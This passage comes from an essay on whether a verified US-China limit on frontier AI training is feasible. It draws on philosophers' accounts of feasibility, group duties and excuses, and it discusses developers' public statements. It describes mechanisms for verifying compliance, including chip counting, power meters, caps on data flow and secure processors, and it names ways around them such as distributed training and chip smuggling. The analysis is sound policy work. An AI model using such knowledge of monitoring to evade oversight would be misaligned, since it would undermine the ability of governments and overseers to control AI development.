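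The Court gave "feasible" and "prudent" different meanings, which a lower court restated when it took the case up again in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park, Inc. v. Volpe* (1972). An alternative route is feasible unless building it would be contrary to "sound engineering". It is prudent unless it involves "truly unusual factors", or cost or disruption to the community of "extraordinary magnitudes". Even the officials who defended the highway accepted that "feasible" left them little discretion. They claimed discretion under "prudent", but the Court allowed them much less than they wanted. It reasoned that ordinary costs nearly always favour building through the park, since the public already owns the land and nobody lives there. If those costs counted equally with preservation, the law would have given parks almost no protection.

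The statute is in effect a rule for judging necessity claims. Under a similar rule, a developer who wanted to train a dangerous system would have to show either that the safer course couldn't work as a matter of engineering or that its costs were far beyond the usual. Lost revenue wouldn't be enough, because every safer course costs somebody revenue. The comparison is imperfect because Congress had decided in advance that parks came first, and nobody has passed such a law about AI. A highway department can also choose another route without a rival power's cooperation, while a safer course in AI may require it.

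### Sorting the obstacles to a US-China limit

*On the Notion of Political Feasibility*, an article in the European Journal of Political Research, argues that people use "political feasibility" much less precisely than "technical feasibility". To call a proposal technically infeasible, you have to be able to name the constraint it breaks. Räikkä does use the political term clearly, calling a proposal politically infeasible if people lack the will to carry it out, even if they could. A limit on AI is technically feasible if the two governments could enforce it once they both wanted to, and politically feasible if someone could get them to want it.

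Published algorithms are the nearest thing to a hard constraint, because nobody can recall an idea from every person and computer that has it. The limit doesn't require that, but better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, so a fixed cap allows more capable models every year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. At the slow rate, it would take about 3,700 chips after three years, and the governments could keep lowering the cap. At the fast rate, it would take fewer than 30 chips after two years, and counting chips would be close to useless. Barnett therefore thinks a limit lasting more than a few months would need some restrictions on research. These would be hard to enforce, but it would help that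 relatively few people can advance the frontier and that a government would struggle to recruit them in secret.

Hidden training is a softer obstacle, because better methods can make it easier to detect. But distributed training can make it harder to detect, because developers spread one job over many small sites, each of which may be too small to attract an inspector.

The limit is currently easier to enforce because few factories make high-end AI chips and new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature. New chips are therefore much easier to track than those already sold, some of which smugglers have moved without leaving records. As more chips end up in unknown places, the narrow supply chain will become less useful for enforcing the limit.

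Treaty procedure is also a soft constraint, although few people would try to change it. The US Constitution requires a two-thirds Senate vote to approve a treaty, so in practice a president has to find the votes or use an executive agreement, which doesn't need that vote but is easier for a successor to abandon. The rule makes a treaty less likely but not impossible. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite their deep distrust of each other.

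The remaining obstacle is leaders' attitudes, which are a soft constraint for everyone except the leaders themselves and can change faster than a chip factory can. Barnett thinks that world leaders are unlikely to accept comparable inspections of AI today, but might accept them if they came to believe that the alternative was a race to catastrophe.

Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse. The ratings are his own judgements, and he works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has campaigned for a halt. Of the ten technical pathways, he rates five as almost impossible to reverse, four as difficult and one as reversible. Of the five political pathways, he rates none as almost impossible to reverse, two as difficult (dependence on AI across society, and a more divided or hostile world) and three as reversible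 (lobbying by AI companies, refusal of inspections, and lack of enforcement).

If he is even roughly right, people who dismiss a halt as politically infeasible are citing the part of the problem that is easiest to reverse. But that doesn't mean anyone will reverse it, and a technical advantage doesn't help governments that never use it.

### How well each side could check the other

Scher and Thiergart (2024) give the most detailed evidence on technical feasibility in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They ask how the United States and China could check each other's compliance if the likely cheat were a state with plenty of money and skill. Their judgements on the methods that matter most for a limit on training are as follows.

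| Method | What it would check | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Where chips are | Could start at once, if inspectors get into the data centres |
| Chips report their own location | Where chips are | Probably needs better protection against tampering |
| Meters record power use | Whether chips are training a model | Likely difficult to rely on, though temporary access to code would help |
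| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | Whether chips are training a model | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology |
| A secure processor watches each chip | Whether chips are training a model | One version could take less than two years to design and test |
| Inspectors re-run a sample of the declared work | Whether declared work is genuine | Needs a data centre that both sides trust, "a tall order" |
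| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Many kinds of claim | Likely effective, with strong precedent |

The limit on data flow shows how such a method can work. Chips that train a model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data, while a chatbot answering questions sends out only text. Inspectors could let a group of perhaps 128 chips communicate freely with each other but allow only a little data in and out of the group. The group could then run a chatbot but couldn't efficiently join a large training run elsewhere.

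Scher and Thiergart conclude that verifying many kinds of agreement is likely feasible even if governments need it very soon, but they also say that the vast majority of the approaches they studied need years of research. Both can be true because physical access can often replace technology. A government that lets foreign inspectors walk through its data centres doesn't need a tamper-proof chip to prove where its hardware is. Two years later, Barnett was still calling for monitoring mechanisms to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations, so inspectors may have to rely on access for some time.

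All these judgements assume "substantial political will", by which Scher and Thiergart mean committed support from key decision-makers. That is a fair assumption for the two governments taken together, because the scalar test also measures how likely agents are to succeed if they try, and two governments that admit each other's inspectors are trying. But for Washington alone, Beijing's will is one of the soft constraints, and the study doesn't measure it. The study also doesn't estimate whether political will would survive a change of leader, or how much intrusion each side would tolerate before withdrawing.

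The technical and political obstacles to limiting AI depend on each other. Better verification technology reduces the political will that a limit requires, because inspections can be less intrusive. We therefore can't treat the readiness of the tools and the chance of an agreement as independent numbers and multiply them together.

### When time runs out

A soft constraint can be as final as a hard one if there isn't time to remove it. Brennan and Southwood discuss a case from the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong in which Adams has promised to meet Brown at six o'clock but goes to a film at five, at a cinema 65 minutes from the meeting place. Distance is a soft constraint, and with two hours to spare it would hardly matter. But once Adams is in his seat at five, he can't get there by six, however hard he tries.

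More generally, let T be the shortest time in which an agent could remove an obstacle, and let D be the time left before the deadline. If T is greater than D, the chance of success by the deadline is zero even if the agent tries, as with a hard constraint. If someone extends the deadline far enough, the obstacle is soft again.

Lack of time is the best argument for calling a limit infeasible next year. If the limit depends on a secure processor that takes 18 months to develop, the two governments can't have it working by January. But the deadline rules out only that version of the limit. Inspectors with cameras could start sooner, and governments could switch to better equipment later. So when someone says there is no time for a limit, we should ask which version they mean and who set the deadline, since a company can move its own launch date.

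Other deadlines come from events, and these are what Barnett means by a closing window. The clearest example is the training of a catastrophically dangerous model, which for him includes any system that could do enough AI research to produce a dangerous successor. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it. The largest openly available models fit in about one terabyte, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. Even a government that deleted every copy couldn't prove to its rival that it had. Once a dangerous model had been trained, a cap on training would be too late for that model, and inspectors would have to watch every cluster capable of running it. If someone had released the model publicly, watching them all could be effectively impossible.

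The same obstacle can therefore be soft in 2026 and practically hard a few years later. This weakens the common argument that governments should keep building now and negotiate once a limit becomes feasible. Inspection tools and public support may improve in the meantime, but chips will spread, algorithms will get better, and more people will depend on AI for work and companionship.

Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are. Governments might discover that they had passed one only afterwards, so he recommends acting early. This uncertainty alone wouldn't justify an immediate halt, since one could say the same in any year about any technology with an unknown threshold, and Barnett doesn't claim that it would. He proposes tracking existing chips, keeping the supply chain narrow, developing monitoring equipment, requiring companies to report what their systems can do,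 and talking to China. None of these stops anyone from training a model, and he expects them to cost relatively little. A government that thinks a limit is infeasible today could adopt all of them while it continues to develop AI.

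## Who is supposed to act: "ought implies can" for companies, states and humanity

The claim that a halt to AI training is infeasible is incomplete, because it leaves out who is unable to achieve it. No single engineer or company can halt AI training around the world. The US government could do more than either, and the American and Chinese governments together could do more still.

"Ought implies can" excuses only the agent who lacks the ability, so we need to name the agent. Your inability to swim out to a drowning woman doesn't excuse the lifeguard standing next to you. Likewise, a company that proves it can't stop the AI race by itself hasn't shown that the US government can't.

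Lawford-Smith (2010) argues in *Feasibility Constraints for Political Theories* that people who dispute whether something is feasible may have different agents in mind. They really disagree only if their answers still differ once they settle on the same agent.

### One picker, a union and a crowd

Lawford-Smith uses her vineyard to show why the agent matters. The grapes will rot unless someone picks them soon. She counts an outcome O as feasible, in the yes-or-no sense, if some agent has an action A available in the relevant period that gives O a chance above zero:

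O is feasible if and only if there is an A such that P(O | A) > 0

If only one picker lives nearby, she can save some of the grapes, but her chance of saving them all is zero or very close to it, however hard she works. If a fruit-pickers' union is in the area and has no other work, the chance of saving them all is very high.

Suppose that fifty strangers are standing at the gate. There are enough of them to pick the grapes, but they have no union. Lawford-Smith thinks that whether they can save the grapes depends on how well they are organised. If they can make decisions as a group and coordinate their work, they count as an agent and can do it. If one of them wants to pick and the others don't, there is no group agent. The scalar test requires us to suppose that an agent tries, and Lawford-Smith doesn't allow us to suppose this of a crowd that can't make decisions as a group.

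The organisation a group needs surely depends on the task. Fifty willing strangers could probably pick a vineyard's grapes without any procedure, if each of them took a row, but they couldn't run a winery that way. Enforcing a verified limit on AI training is more like running a winery, because somebody has to set the cap, choose the inspectors and decide what to do about a suspicious reading.

The strangers could also form a union, but nobody can do that without at least one other willing person. Lawford-Smith doesn't want to call an outcome feasible just because everyone could take steps that would together produce it. By that standard, ending global poverty would be feasible, since every country could do its part if all the others did theirs. She avoids this conclusion by choosing one agent and treating everyone else's choices as part of that agent's circumstances.

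She also distinguishes an action being feasible *for* someone from it being feasible *that* they do it. If Stephanie could make Jonathan run ten kilometres by threatening to put dairy in his vegan meals, then it is feasible that he runs that far, regardless of what he could do of his own accord. Similarly, it may be feasible that every American company stops training frontier models, because Congress could make them stop, even if no company could persuade the rest.

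One agent can also find it much easier than another to bring about the same outcome. Kim Jong-un could easily let North Koreans leave the country, but Australia can't easily take them in, because that depends on Kim. China's reluctance to admit inspectors constrains the United States in the same way.

### Whether an unorganised group can have duties

A company or a state is a group agent, meaning it has a procedure for making decisions and acting on them. An unorganised group, such as all AI developers or humanity, has no such procedure. Politicians attribute duties to both kinds of group. In 2012 Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General of the United Nations, said that the international community had a moral responsibility to stop the bloodshed in Syria. No single state could do that, so he can't have meant that each state had a duty to do it alone.

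In *Group Duties*, Stephanie Collins (2019) tries to work out what such statements could mean. She calls a group a *collective* if it has a decision procedure that it operates more or less rationally and that can take account of moral considerations. The United Kingdom is a collective because its parliament, ministries and courts make decisions and assign people roles in carrying them out. A *coalition* is a set of agents who share a goal and are disposed to work together towards it, but lack such a procedure. Her example is people with conservative values in Britain and America. Every other set of agents is a *combination*. She includes the international community in this category because its member states have different goals and values.

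Collins holds that only collectives can have duties of their own. Her argument in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013) runs roughly as follows:

1. Only moral agents can have duties to act, and a group is a moral agent only if it has enough structure.
2. An agent can have a duty only to do what it is able to do.
3. So an unorganised group can't have a duty to act, and it is doubtful that an individual can have a duty to do what only a group could do.

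This seems to leave nobody with a duty in the cases where people most need to organise. Collins fills this gap with collectivisation duties. Each person may have a duty to take steps towards forming a collective, and once the collective exists it has a duty to act. *Group Duties* also describes coordination duties, which require each person to respond to what the others do, with the aim of achieving the result. At the vineyard, a stranger who proposes electing a foreman is helping to form a collective, while one who starts at the bottom of the hill because the others have started at the top is coordinating with them.

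Other philosophers think that an unorganised group can have a duty of its own. Bill Wringe distinguishes the group that has an obligation from the people the obligation is addressed to. If a teacher tells a class to leave the room tidy, the class has the obligation, but only the individual pupils can hear her and pick up the chairs. On Wringe's view, humanity as a whole can have an obligation even though only individuals can respond to it.

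Felix Pinkert and Anne Schwenkenbecher base shared duties on joint ability. Suppose a tree has fallen on a cyclist and two strangers are walking past. Neither can lift the tree alone, but they can lift it together without first forming an organization. It is natural to say that they ought to lift it and that they hold this duty together. Schwenkenbecher does not think the same is true of humanity, because humanity as a whole cannot act jointly.

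Sean Aas argues in *Distributing Collective Obligation* that an unorganised group has an obligation when each member has a duty to be ready to do their part, and their being ready makes it likely enough that the group will act. Aas counts anything that can act as an agent, and takes being able to act to mean being able to succeed by trying. The strangers on the road meet his conditions. Humanity probably doesn't, because billions of people could be ready to limit AI and still not know what to do next.

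The disagreement is over whether people need a decision procedure before they can decide something together. In *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, a commentary on Collins's book, Gunnar Björnsson challenges her argument that they do. The tree example seems to favour her critics, because each stranger can ask "What should we do?" and see the answer. Collins can reply that each stranger has a duty to take hold of the tree once the other is willing, and that these individual duties cover everything we wanted to say.

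The dispute has limited importance for a claim about AI, because on either view individuals may have duties even if humanity isn't an agent. If Wringe is right, humanity may have an obligation to limit dangerous AI, and individuals have to respond to it. If Collins is right, humanity has no such obligation, but individuals may have duties to organise.

### Whether feasibility is always somebody's ability

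Southwood objects to treating feasibility as an agent's ability. An ability, such as the ability to speak French, must belong to someone and be an ability to do something. If feasibility works the same way and humanity isn't an agent, then claims about what is feasible for humanity are never true, unless we reinterpret them as claims about individuals.

He sees problems with both options. Many important political questions are about whether a divided set of people could become organised, or could agree on enough that they wouldn't need to, and it would be odd if everyone who asked them were confused. But if we ask only about individuals, we miss obstacles in the relations between them. Each member of a group may be able to do her part even though the members can't work together. For example, the United States and China might each be able to open their own data centres, while each refuses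 to let in the other's monitoring equipment for fear of spyware.

Institutions raise a similar problem. Whether democracy is feasible in Equatorial Guinea is a different question from whether any person or group could establish it there, since it might only be able to grow gradually and then survive because of social norms. Southwood points out that social scientists often study such questions about institutions, such as whether a pattern of cooperation is stable or whether two institutions are compatible. We could similarly ask whether mutual inspection of AI training would survive a false alarm.

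One reply is that only agents do things, so things can be feasible only for agents. Southwood answers that feasibility may concern how we are as well as what we do.

He seems right that these questions make sense, but we can't use them to decide whom to excuse. Even if a limit is infeasible as an institution, a government may be able to take a useful step towards it. And even if no existing agent can create a limit, one may develop from smaller agreements that nobody designed for that purpose. So anyone who defends risky AI by pointing to each agent's weakness has to also show that a limit couldn't develop this way.

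### Two doctors who go golfing

Estlund describes a case in which it is hard to find anyone who failed in a duty. A patient will die unless Slice operates on him and Patch then stitches the wound. If Slice cuts and nobody stitches, the patient will die in agony. If Slice doesn't cut, there is nothing for Patch to stitch. Both doctors go golfing, and the patient dies. Each would have gone golfing even if the other had come to the hospital.

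It would have been cruel for Slice to operate when Patch wasn't coming, and Patch could have done nothing without Slice there. Philosophers dispute whether a person's duty depends on what others will in fact do, but here it is hard to say that Slice should have operated.

In symbols, let s stand for "Slice operates" and p for "Patch stitches". It seems that they ought to save him together:

O(s and p)

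But it doesn't seem that Slice ought to do s if Patch doesn't do p, or that Patch ought to do p if Slice doesn't do s. So each can say that he did nothing wrong given what the other did, even though the patient died.

In *What's Unjust About Structural Injustice?*, Estlund (2020) offers a way to test whether the patient's death was wrong or only unfortunate, which is to ask whether it warrants resentment or indignation. If a hurricane destroys your house, resenting the hurricane is a mistake. But the patient's widow seems entitled to resent what happened, since two people who could have saved her husband played golf instead. Estlund calls the general difficulty of explaining how something can be wrong when there are no culprits "the culprit problem".

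Estlund's own proposal, in *The Puzzle of Plural Obligation* (2019), is that a moral requirement can apply to several agents who don't form a group agent, whether or not it puts any one of them under an obligation. Slice and Patch were together required to save the patient, and they failed. This explains why the patient's death was wrong, but leaves the puzzle of what such a requirement amounts to when nobody in particular has to obey it. Estlund argues that anyone who believes in social justice faces the same puzzle, because a society's members may not form an agent either.

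Another solution is to show that individuals are at fault after all. Robert Goodin's *Excused by the unwillingness of others?* (2012) starts from the point that nobody is excused from a duty just because he is unwilling to do it. Other people's unwillingness may excuse me from my part in a joint task, but only if I was willing to do it if they were. If everyone is unwilling, nobody is excused by the unwillingness of the others. Slice would have gone golfing even if Patch had come, so Patch's absence doesn't excuse Slice, and the same is true of Patch.

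Estlund could correctly reply that Slice doesn't need an excuse for not operating, because operating alone would have been wrong. But Slice was still at fault for not being ready to operate if Patch came, and Patch was at fault in the same way. On this reading, each doctor failed in a duty to be ready to do his part, though neither had a duty to turn up regardless of what the other did.

Suppose, however, that Patch had been in a coma that day. Slice would have been just as unready, but the patient's death would no longer seem wrong in the same way, because the two doctors couldn't have saved him. So the doctors' ability to save him together matters as well as their unreadiness. Pinkert and Schwenkenbecher emphasise this condition of joint ability.

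Suppose instead that both doctors were willing, but each had good reason to believe that the other had left town, and neither had a phone. Goodin's principle excuses both of them, which seems right. Aas's conditions don't yield an obligation either, because being ready wouldn't have led them to act. Estlund's requirement on the pair is harder to apply. If it still holds, they have violated it only because they had bad information.

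If the doctors can phone each other, Collins has the best advice. Each should call the other and say that he is willing to come. If Slice calls and Patch refuses, Slice has done what he could and Patch is at fault. Collins's account covers what each doctor should do on the day and Goodin's covers whom to blame afterwards, so both can be right. Together they leave fewer cases in which we have to say that a wrong was done but no one is at fault.

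There may still be some. Estlund's 2020 paper was about structural injustice, such as a housing market that leaves a single mother close to homelessness although her landlord and estate agent have behaved decently. He didn't decide whether such a case could be wrong if nobody at all was at fault, and he was still working on the question in a 2025 talk, *Is Purely Structural Wrong an Illusion?*

### "We would stop if they would"

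AI developers and governments often resemble Slice and Patch. Each company declines to stop because its rivals won't. Under Goodin's principle, whether this excuses a company depends on whether it would stop if the others did.

If it would, it has an excuse for not doing its part in a joint halt. But unlike the lone protester who stays at home, it is also adding to the danger, and it needs a separate argument for that.

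If no company would stop even if the others did, the others' unwillingness to stop doesn't excuse any of them, although they may all be telling the truth about it.

Every company might sincerely say that it would stop if the others did. In that case, all of them are willing to stop together, but they lack assurance that the others mean it, or a way to stop at the same time. That is a good reason to build inspection systems and agree on a date, but a poor reason to call a joint halt infeasible, since each company is waiting for something the others say they are ready to give.

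Anyone can claim to be willing, so we need better evidence than a statement. A company can provide it by naming the training runs it would stop, letting outsiders check that it has stopped them, and supporting laws that would bind it along with its rivals.

Lawford-Smith considers a case in which I am sure that you won't do your part in a joint project, so I arrange to do it without you. You then escape the duty to take part because of your own unreliability. She thinks that you may still deserve blame for being so unreliable, and may have other duties as a result. Similarly, if a government is known for abandoning agreements, others may not ask it to join one. It couldn't fairly cite the lack of invitations as proof that cooperation was infeasible.

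### Five agents and one limit

When the head of an AI company says "we can't stop this, so we have to build it", the first "we" may mean humanity and the second the company. Even if humanity can't organise a halt, it doesn't follow that the company can't refrain from training its next model.

The table lists five agents that "we" could mean in an argument about the US-China limit. "Alone" means without cooperation from anyone outside the group.

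| Agent | What it can do alone | What it can do only with others | A step towards joint action |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Stop its own training runs and let outsiders check | Keep rivals from training similar models | Name the runs it would stop if its rivals stopped theirs |
| The leading companies together | Pause at the same time, if the law allows | Bind newcomers and state projects | Ask governments for permission and hire a common auditor |
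| The US government | Cap training at home and pay for inspection research | Verify what happens in Chinese data centres | Offer to open some American sites if China opens some of its own |
| The United States and China | Cap training in both countries and inspect each other | Control training in third countries | Set up a joint commission |
| Humanity | Very little as a group, until it has a way of deciding | There is nobody else to ask | Individuals and states have to take the steps |

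A single company clearly can't create the limit. But it is a group agent, so it can have duties about its own conduct. Its members also have what Collins calls membership duties, which require them to use their roles to help the group do what it should. An engineer can't halt a training run by herself, but she can report a danger, and the chief executive can do much more. Amodei's three-step plan for pacing AI development starts at this level, with outside evaluators inside his own company, then moves to coordination between companies and finally between governments.

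The leading companies together have much more power than any one of them, but they aren't a group agent. They are probably a combination in Collins's classification, since each wants to beat the others, though they could become a coalition if they all came to want a slower pace. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may also break competition law, even if their motives are good. If the law forbids such an agreement, the companies have no lawful way to pause together, but it may still be feasible for a government to permit or impose the pause.

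The US government can therefore solve a problem that the companies can't solve for themselves. It can make one rule for all of them and punish those who break it, so no company has to trust its rivals. This makes the companies' failure to coordinate weak evidence that a domestic limit is infeasible, and better evidence that they need a law.

The US government is made up of people who can each do only part of the job. No senator can approve a treaty alone. But if the government has a duty to seek a limit, each senator has a duty to do her part by voting and persuading others, and having only one vote doesn't excuse her from it.

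The problem is harder for the United States and China because no government has authority over both. Each is a collective in Collins's sense. She allows even a dictatorship to count, so China's system of government doesn't disqualify it. Together, the two are currently only a combination. If Collins is right, the pair has no duty to impose a limit, though each government may have a duty to help create a body that could.

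That body might not need to be very elaborate. Collins accepts that a group that decides only by unanimous vote can be a collective, provided it can still decide rationally. A joint commission on which each country had a veto could therefore count as a group agent. But if the two countries used their vetoes so often that the commission couldn't decide anything, it wouldn't really be an agent. Each government can take the first step only for itself, by sending delegates with the authority to make agreements.

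A commission of two wouldn't control every developer either. Some of the most important chip factories are in Taiwan, and a third country might host the training runs that the two powers had banned. The two governments could pressure other countries, but would eventually need some of them to join.

Humanity includes everyone who could build a dangerous AI, so if all its members held back, no one would have a rival to fear. But humanity, if it is an agent at all, is less able to make decisions than a company or a state. The United Nations isn't a substitute, because, as Collins points out, it lacked even the authority to require its members to bring peace to Syria.

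Humanity can't take the first step as a group, so its members have to. Most individuals can do little beyond voting, campaigning and joining organisations. Most American adults in the AP-NORC poll thought that AI was developing too fast, but to form a coalition they would also have to want the same remedy and be willing to work together for it. Somebody who organised even a small part of that majority would create a group that could do things its members couldn't do separately, such as put pressure on a senator.

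## Whether they cannot or will not

When people say that Washington or an AI company "can't" slow down, they may mean that it would fail if it tried, or only that it won't try. The principle that "ought implies can" excuses an agent that would fail however hard it tried. Philosophers disagree about whether it also excuses an agent that would probably succeed but can't bring itself to try.

### Estlund's chicken dance

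Estlund could easily dance like a chicken in the middle of a lecture, but he almost certainly never will. If he somehow had a duty to do it, the fact that he was unlikely to do it wouldn't excuse him.

Since he won't do the dance without trying, we can split the probability in two:

P(he dances) = P(he tries) × P(he dances, given that he tries)

A professor at a lectern almost certainly won't try, but he would almost certainly succeed if he did. The chance that a government will limit AI is likewise the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. A forecast that no government will limit AI could be right because governments won't try or because they would try and fail. On Estlund's view, only the risk of failing bears on whether they are able to limit AI.

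Estlund also considers Bill, who dumps his household rubbish by the side of the road. Bill pleads that he is too selfish to do anything else and can't make himself care. Estlund thinks this explains what Bill does without excusing it. He then imagines Nina making the same plea, then Kim, and eventually everyone alive. If selfishness doesn't excuse Bill, it doesn't excuse any of the others, so it isn't an excuse even if it is part of human nature. By the same reasoning, an executive isn't excused by saying that any company in his position would chase the same profits.

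### The swimmer who is afraid of jellyfish

Southwood and Gilabert describe a harder case for Estlund, in which a champion swimmer's phobia of jellyfish keeps him from a rescue he could easily make. Philosophers call this volitional incapacity, which means that someone can't bring himself to try something he would manage if he tried. It seems harsh to treat the swimmer like Bill, and many people would say he has no duty to swim.

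Wiens goes further in a 2016 paper on motivation and justice, using Estlund's own definition of ability against him. Estlund says that a person is able to do something if he would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. Suppose that Bill sincerely tries to make himself care about the roadside. He reads about pollution, asks his friends to nag him and doesn't give up, but he never comes to care. By Estlund's definition, Bill is unable to motivate himself, and Wiens concludes that limits on motivation can sometimes limit what justice demands.

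Estlund could answer that Bill can drive to the tip without caring about it. But even if Wiens is right, this exception applies only to people who have made a good-faith effort to overcome their reluctance. Few companies that plead market pressure could show that they have made such an effort.

Wiens had already defended motivational limits on other grounds. In *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* (2012), he points out that people ordinarily call things infeasible when the will to do them is missing. Lawford-Smith assumes that agents try, because she doesn't want to let them "off the moral hook". Wiens objects that this gets the order wrong, and he wants to settle what feasibility is before asking whether it limits anyone's duties. He leaves the question about duties open.

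That matters for the argument that risky AI is necessary. If "infeasible" covers whatever people lack the will to do, it is easy to show that a slowdown is infeasible but much harder to show that we should therefore leave it out of the comparison, because the people who lack the will may be the ones making the comparison. Southwood observes that English allows both uses, so a developer can correctly call a slowdown infeasible because nobody wants one, but he can't then treat it like a slowdown that would fail.

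### Telling a phobia from a preference

A strong preference usually gives way when enough is at stake. A parent who sleeps through his daughter's hockey match would get up if the house were on fire. A phobia, however, can persist even when a life depends on overcoming it. To tell whether an agent cannot act or will not, we can therefore ask whether any realistic incentive would get them to act. Zofia Stemplowska has built a theory of feasibility around incentives.

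People with phobias also tend to wish they didn't have them. The swimmer may seek treatment and would be glad if it worked, but Bill is content with his selfishness as long as nobody penalizes him for it. So when an agent says it can't do something, it is fair to ask what it has done to overcome that inability.

Something like a phobia could arise in the way a company makes decisions. If the board voted to stop training and the engineers carried on regardless, the board would have tried and failed, which is ordinary inability. Suppose instead that every director privately favours stopping, but none will propose it because each expects the others to replace anyone who does. The company would stop if the board voted for it, but the vote never takes place. This is probably as close as a company can come to the swimmer's condition. A secret ballot might fix it.

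Distrustful governments are kept from going first by a fear that the other side will cheat. That fear should diminish once inspectors can count the other side's chips, whereas a swimmer with a phobia of jellyfish may stay afraid even after a biologist proves that the ones in the water are harmless.

The developers' conduct in 2026 doesn't look phobic either. Within eight months, Amodei went from dismissing a substantial slowdown to asking for a slower pace, and he explained which evidence had changed his mind. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) recounts that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model was extremely good at hacking. The pause shows that a developer can bring itself to stop for weeks when the evidence is worrying, though stopping for years would be much harder.

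Even if the swimmer has a genuine phobia, he still has duties. He can shout for help, and he shouldn't take a job as a lifeguard. A developer that suspects it could never bring itself to stop has a similar reason to let someone else decide when it must stop.

### The kidnapper's argument

G. A. Cohen proposed an "interpersonal test" for arguments whose premises depend on what somebody chooses to do. To apply it, we vary who gives the argument and who hears it, and see whether it still works as a justification.

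His best-known example is an argument for paying a ransom:

1. Children should be with their parents.
2. The kidnapper won't return this child unless her parents pay him.
3. So her parents should pay him.

A police officer could decently make this argument to the parents. If the kidnapper makes it, the parents can ask why he won't return the child, and he has no good answer, because he is the one making the second premise true. Perhaps the parents should still pay, but the argument doesn't justify the kidnapper's conduct.

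Cohen was writing about tax cuts like the one in 1988, when Nigel Lawson, the British chancellor, cut the top rate of income tax from 60 to 40 per cent. Defenders of such cuts said that talented people would work harder and everyone would benefit. Cohen imagined the talented rich themselves making this argument to the poor. The rich would then have to explain why they would work less hard at the 60 per cent rate when they were able to work just as hard.

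An argument against planning for a slowdown can take the same form:

1. A slowdown works only if AI developers slow down.
2. They will not slow down.
3. So we should plan for a world in which AI development goes on at full speed.

Rodriguez hosts a podcast, so she can state the second premise as an observer. She says that every week a company holds back, its rivals can win over customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to slow down first. If the heads of all the leading companies jointly said this to an audience that had no say in the matter, they would sound like the kidnapper. The audience could ask why they won't slow down, and saying that they are unwilling would not answer the question.

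A single developer can fairly reply that it controls only its own conduct. The kidnapper can make his premise false by releasing his captive, but if one company stops and four carry on, the premise that developers won't slow down is still true. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If only the leader stopped, the frontier would be delayed by roughly that gap.

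The reply rebuts the charge that one company makes the whole premise true, but each company still helps make it true. The leader may contribute more than its lead suggests, because its rivals learn from its models and hurry to match them. Amodei grants that being ahead "accelerates the field".

Suppose five kidnappers are guarding the child, and one of them says that the other four would keep her even if he went home. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why he stays. He could say that he stays to feed her and to keep the others from hurting her. This might justify staying, if he also does what he can to get her released. But he is now relying on the good he does by staying, and we can check whether he does any.

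Amodei's main defence of Anthropic is that a company that builds AI carefully can draw its competitors into better practices, so that the total risk is lower than if the company didn't exist. Whether that is true doesn't depend on whether a slowdown is feasible, and if it is true, it justifies taking part either way.

The effect of this claim also depends on its audience. When a developer tells the public that it can't slow down because its rivals won't, the public may conclude that nothing can be done. Congress can't draw that conclusion, because it could require the rivals to slow down too.

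### Obstacles of one's own making

In one example, Adams has promised to meet Brown at six but goes to a film at five, so he can no longer get there in time. The principle that "ought implies can" seems to release him from his promise. Michael Stocker raised cases of this sort in 1971. Southwood reports that many philosophers reject the principle because it would let people escape a duty by making themselves unable to fulfil it.

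Defenders of the principle answer that Adams broke his duty at five o'clock, when he sat down in the cinema. Either way he is to blame, and he owes Brown at least an apology. So when a company says it can't stop, we should ask when it lost the ability to stop and whether it could have foreseen the problem.

Commercial commitments are the most obvious reason AI companies might be unable to stop. Anthropic has confidentially filed draft papers for a possible share offering and xAI has raised $20 billion, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes Anthropic and OpenAI as competing for market dominance before listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Investors who buy at those prices presumably expect more capable models. A chief executive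 who later wants to stop may face lawsuits, a falling share price and dismissal by the board.

Most of these are costs, however. Wiens gives an example of how a commitment can make an option look unavailable. You have $100 and spend $50 on five units of a good that you could resell for the same price. If you are determined to keep the units, you will say you have only $50 to spend, although you could sell them and have $100 again. He finds the same thing in a remark by Prodipto Ghosh, a former Indian civil servant, who said it was "not feasible" for India to do more than make voluntary cuts in emissions, because doing more would constrain its growth. Ghosh was treating growth as fixed, and a developer that says it can't pause because of its data-centre contracts is often treating its revenue the same way.

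Some commitments remove options. If a company borrowed so heavily that a six-month pause would bankrupt it, pausing might lead its creditors to sell its chips and models to someone less careful. The company would be right that it couldn't both pause and keep its models safe. But it would be responsible for being in that position, unless borrowing that much was the only way to pay for work that made AI safer.

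A company that hasn't yet sold its shares can still avoid some of this by warning investors in the prospectus that it may stop training for long periods, and accepting a lower price. Anthropic's directors have more room than most to do this because it is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance profit against a public purpose. If a company tells investors to expect uninterrupted growth and then cites their expectations as the reason it can't stop, it helped create the constraint itself, like Adams in his cinema seat.

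### What Amodei said in January, September and November

Amodei's statements are worth reading closely, because he thinks AI is dangerous, leads a company that builds it, and changed his position during 2026.

In January, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he didn't see how anyone could persuade them to stop without a way to enforce an agreement. He added that there is so much money in AI that even mild restrictions struggle to pass.

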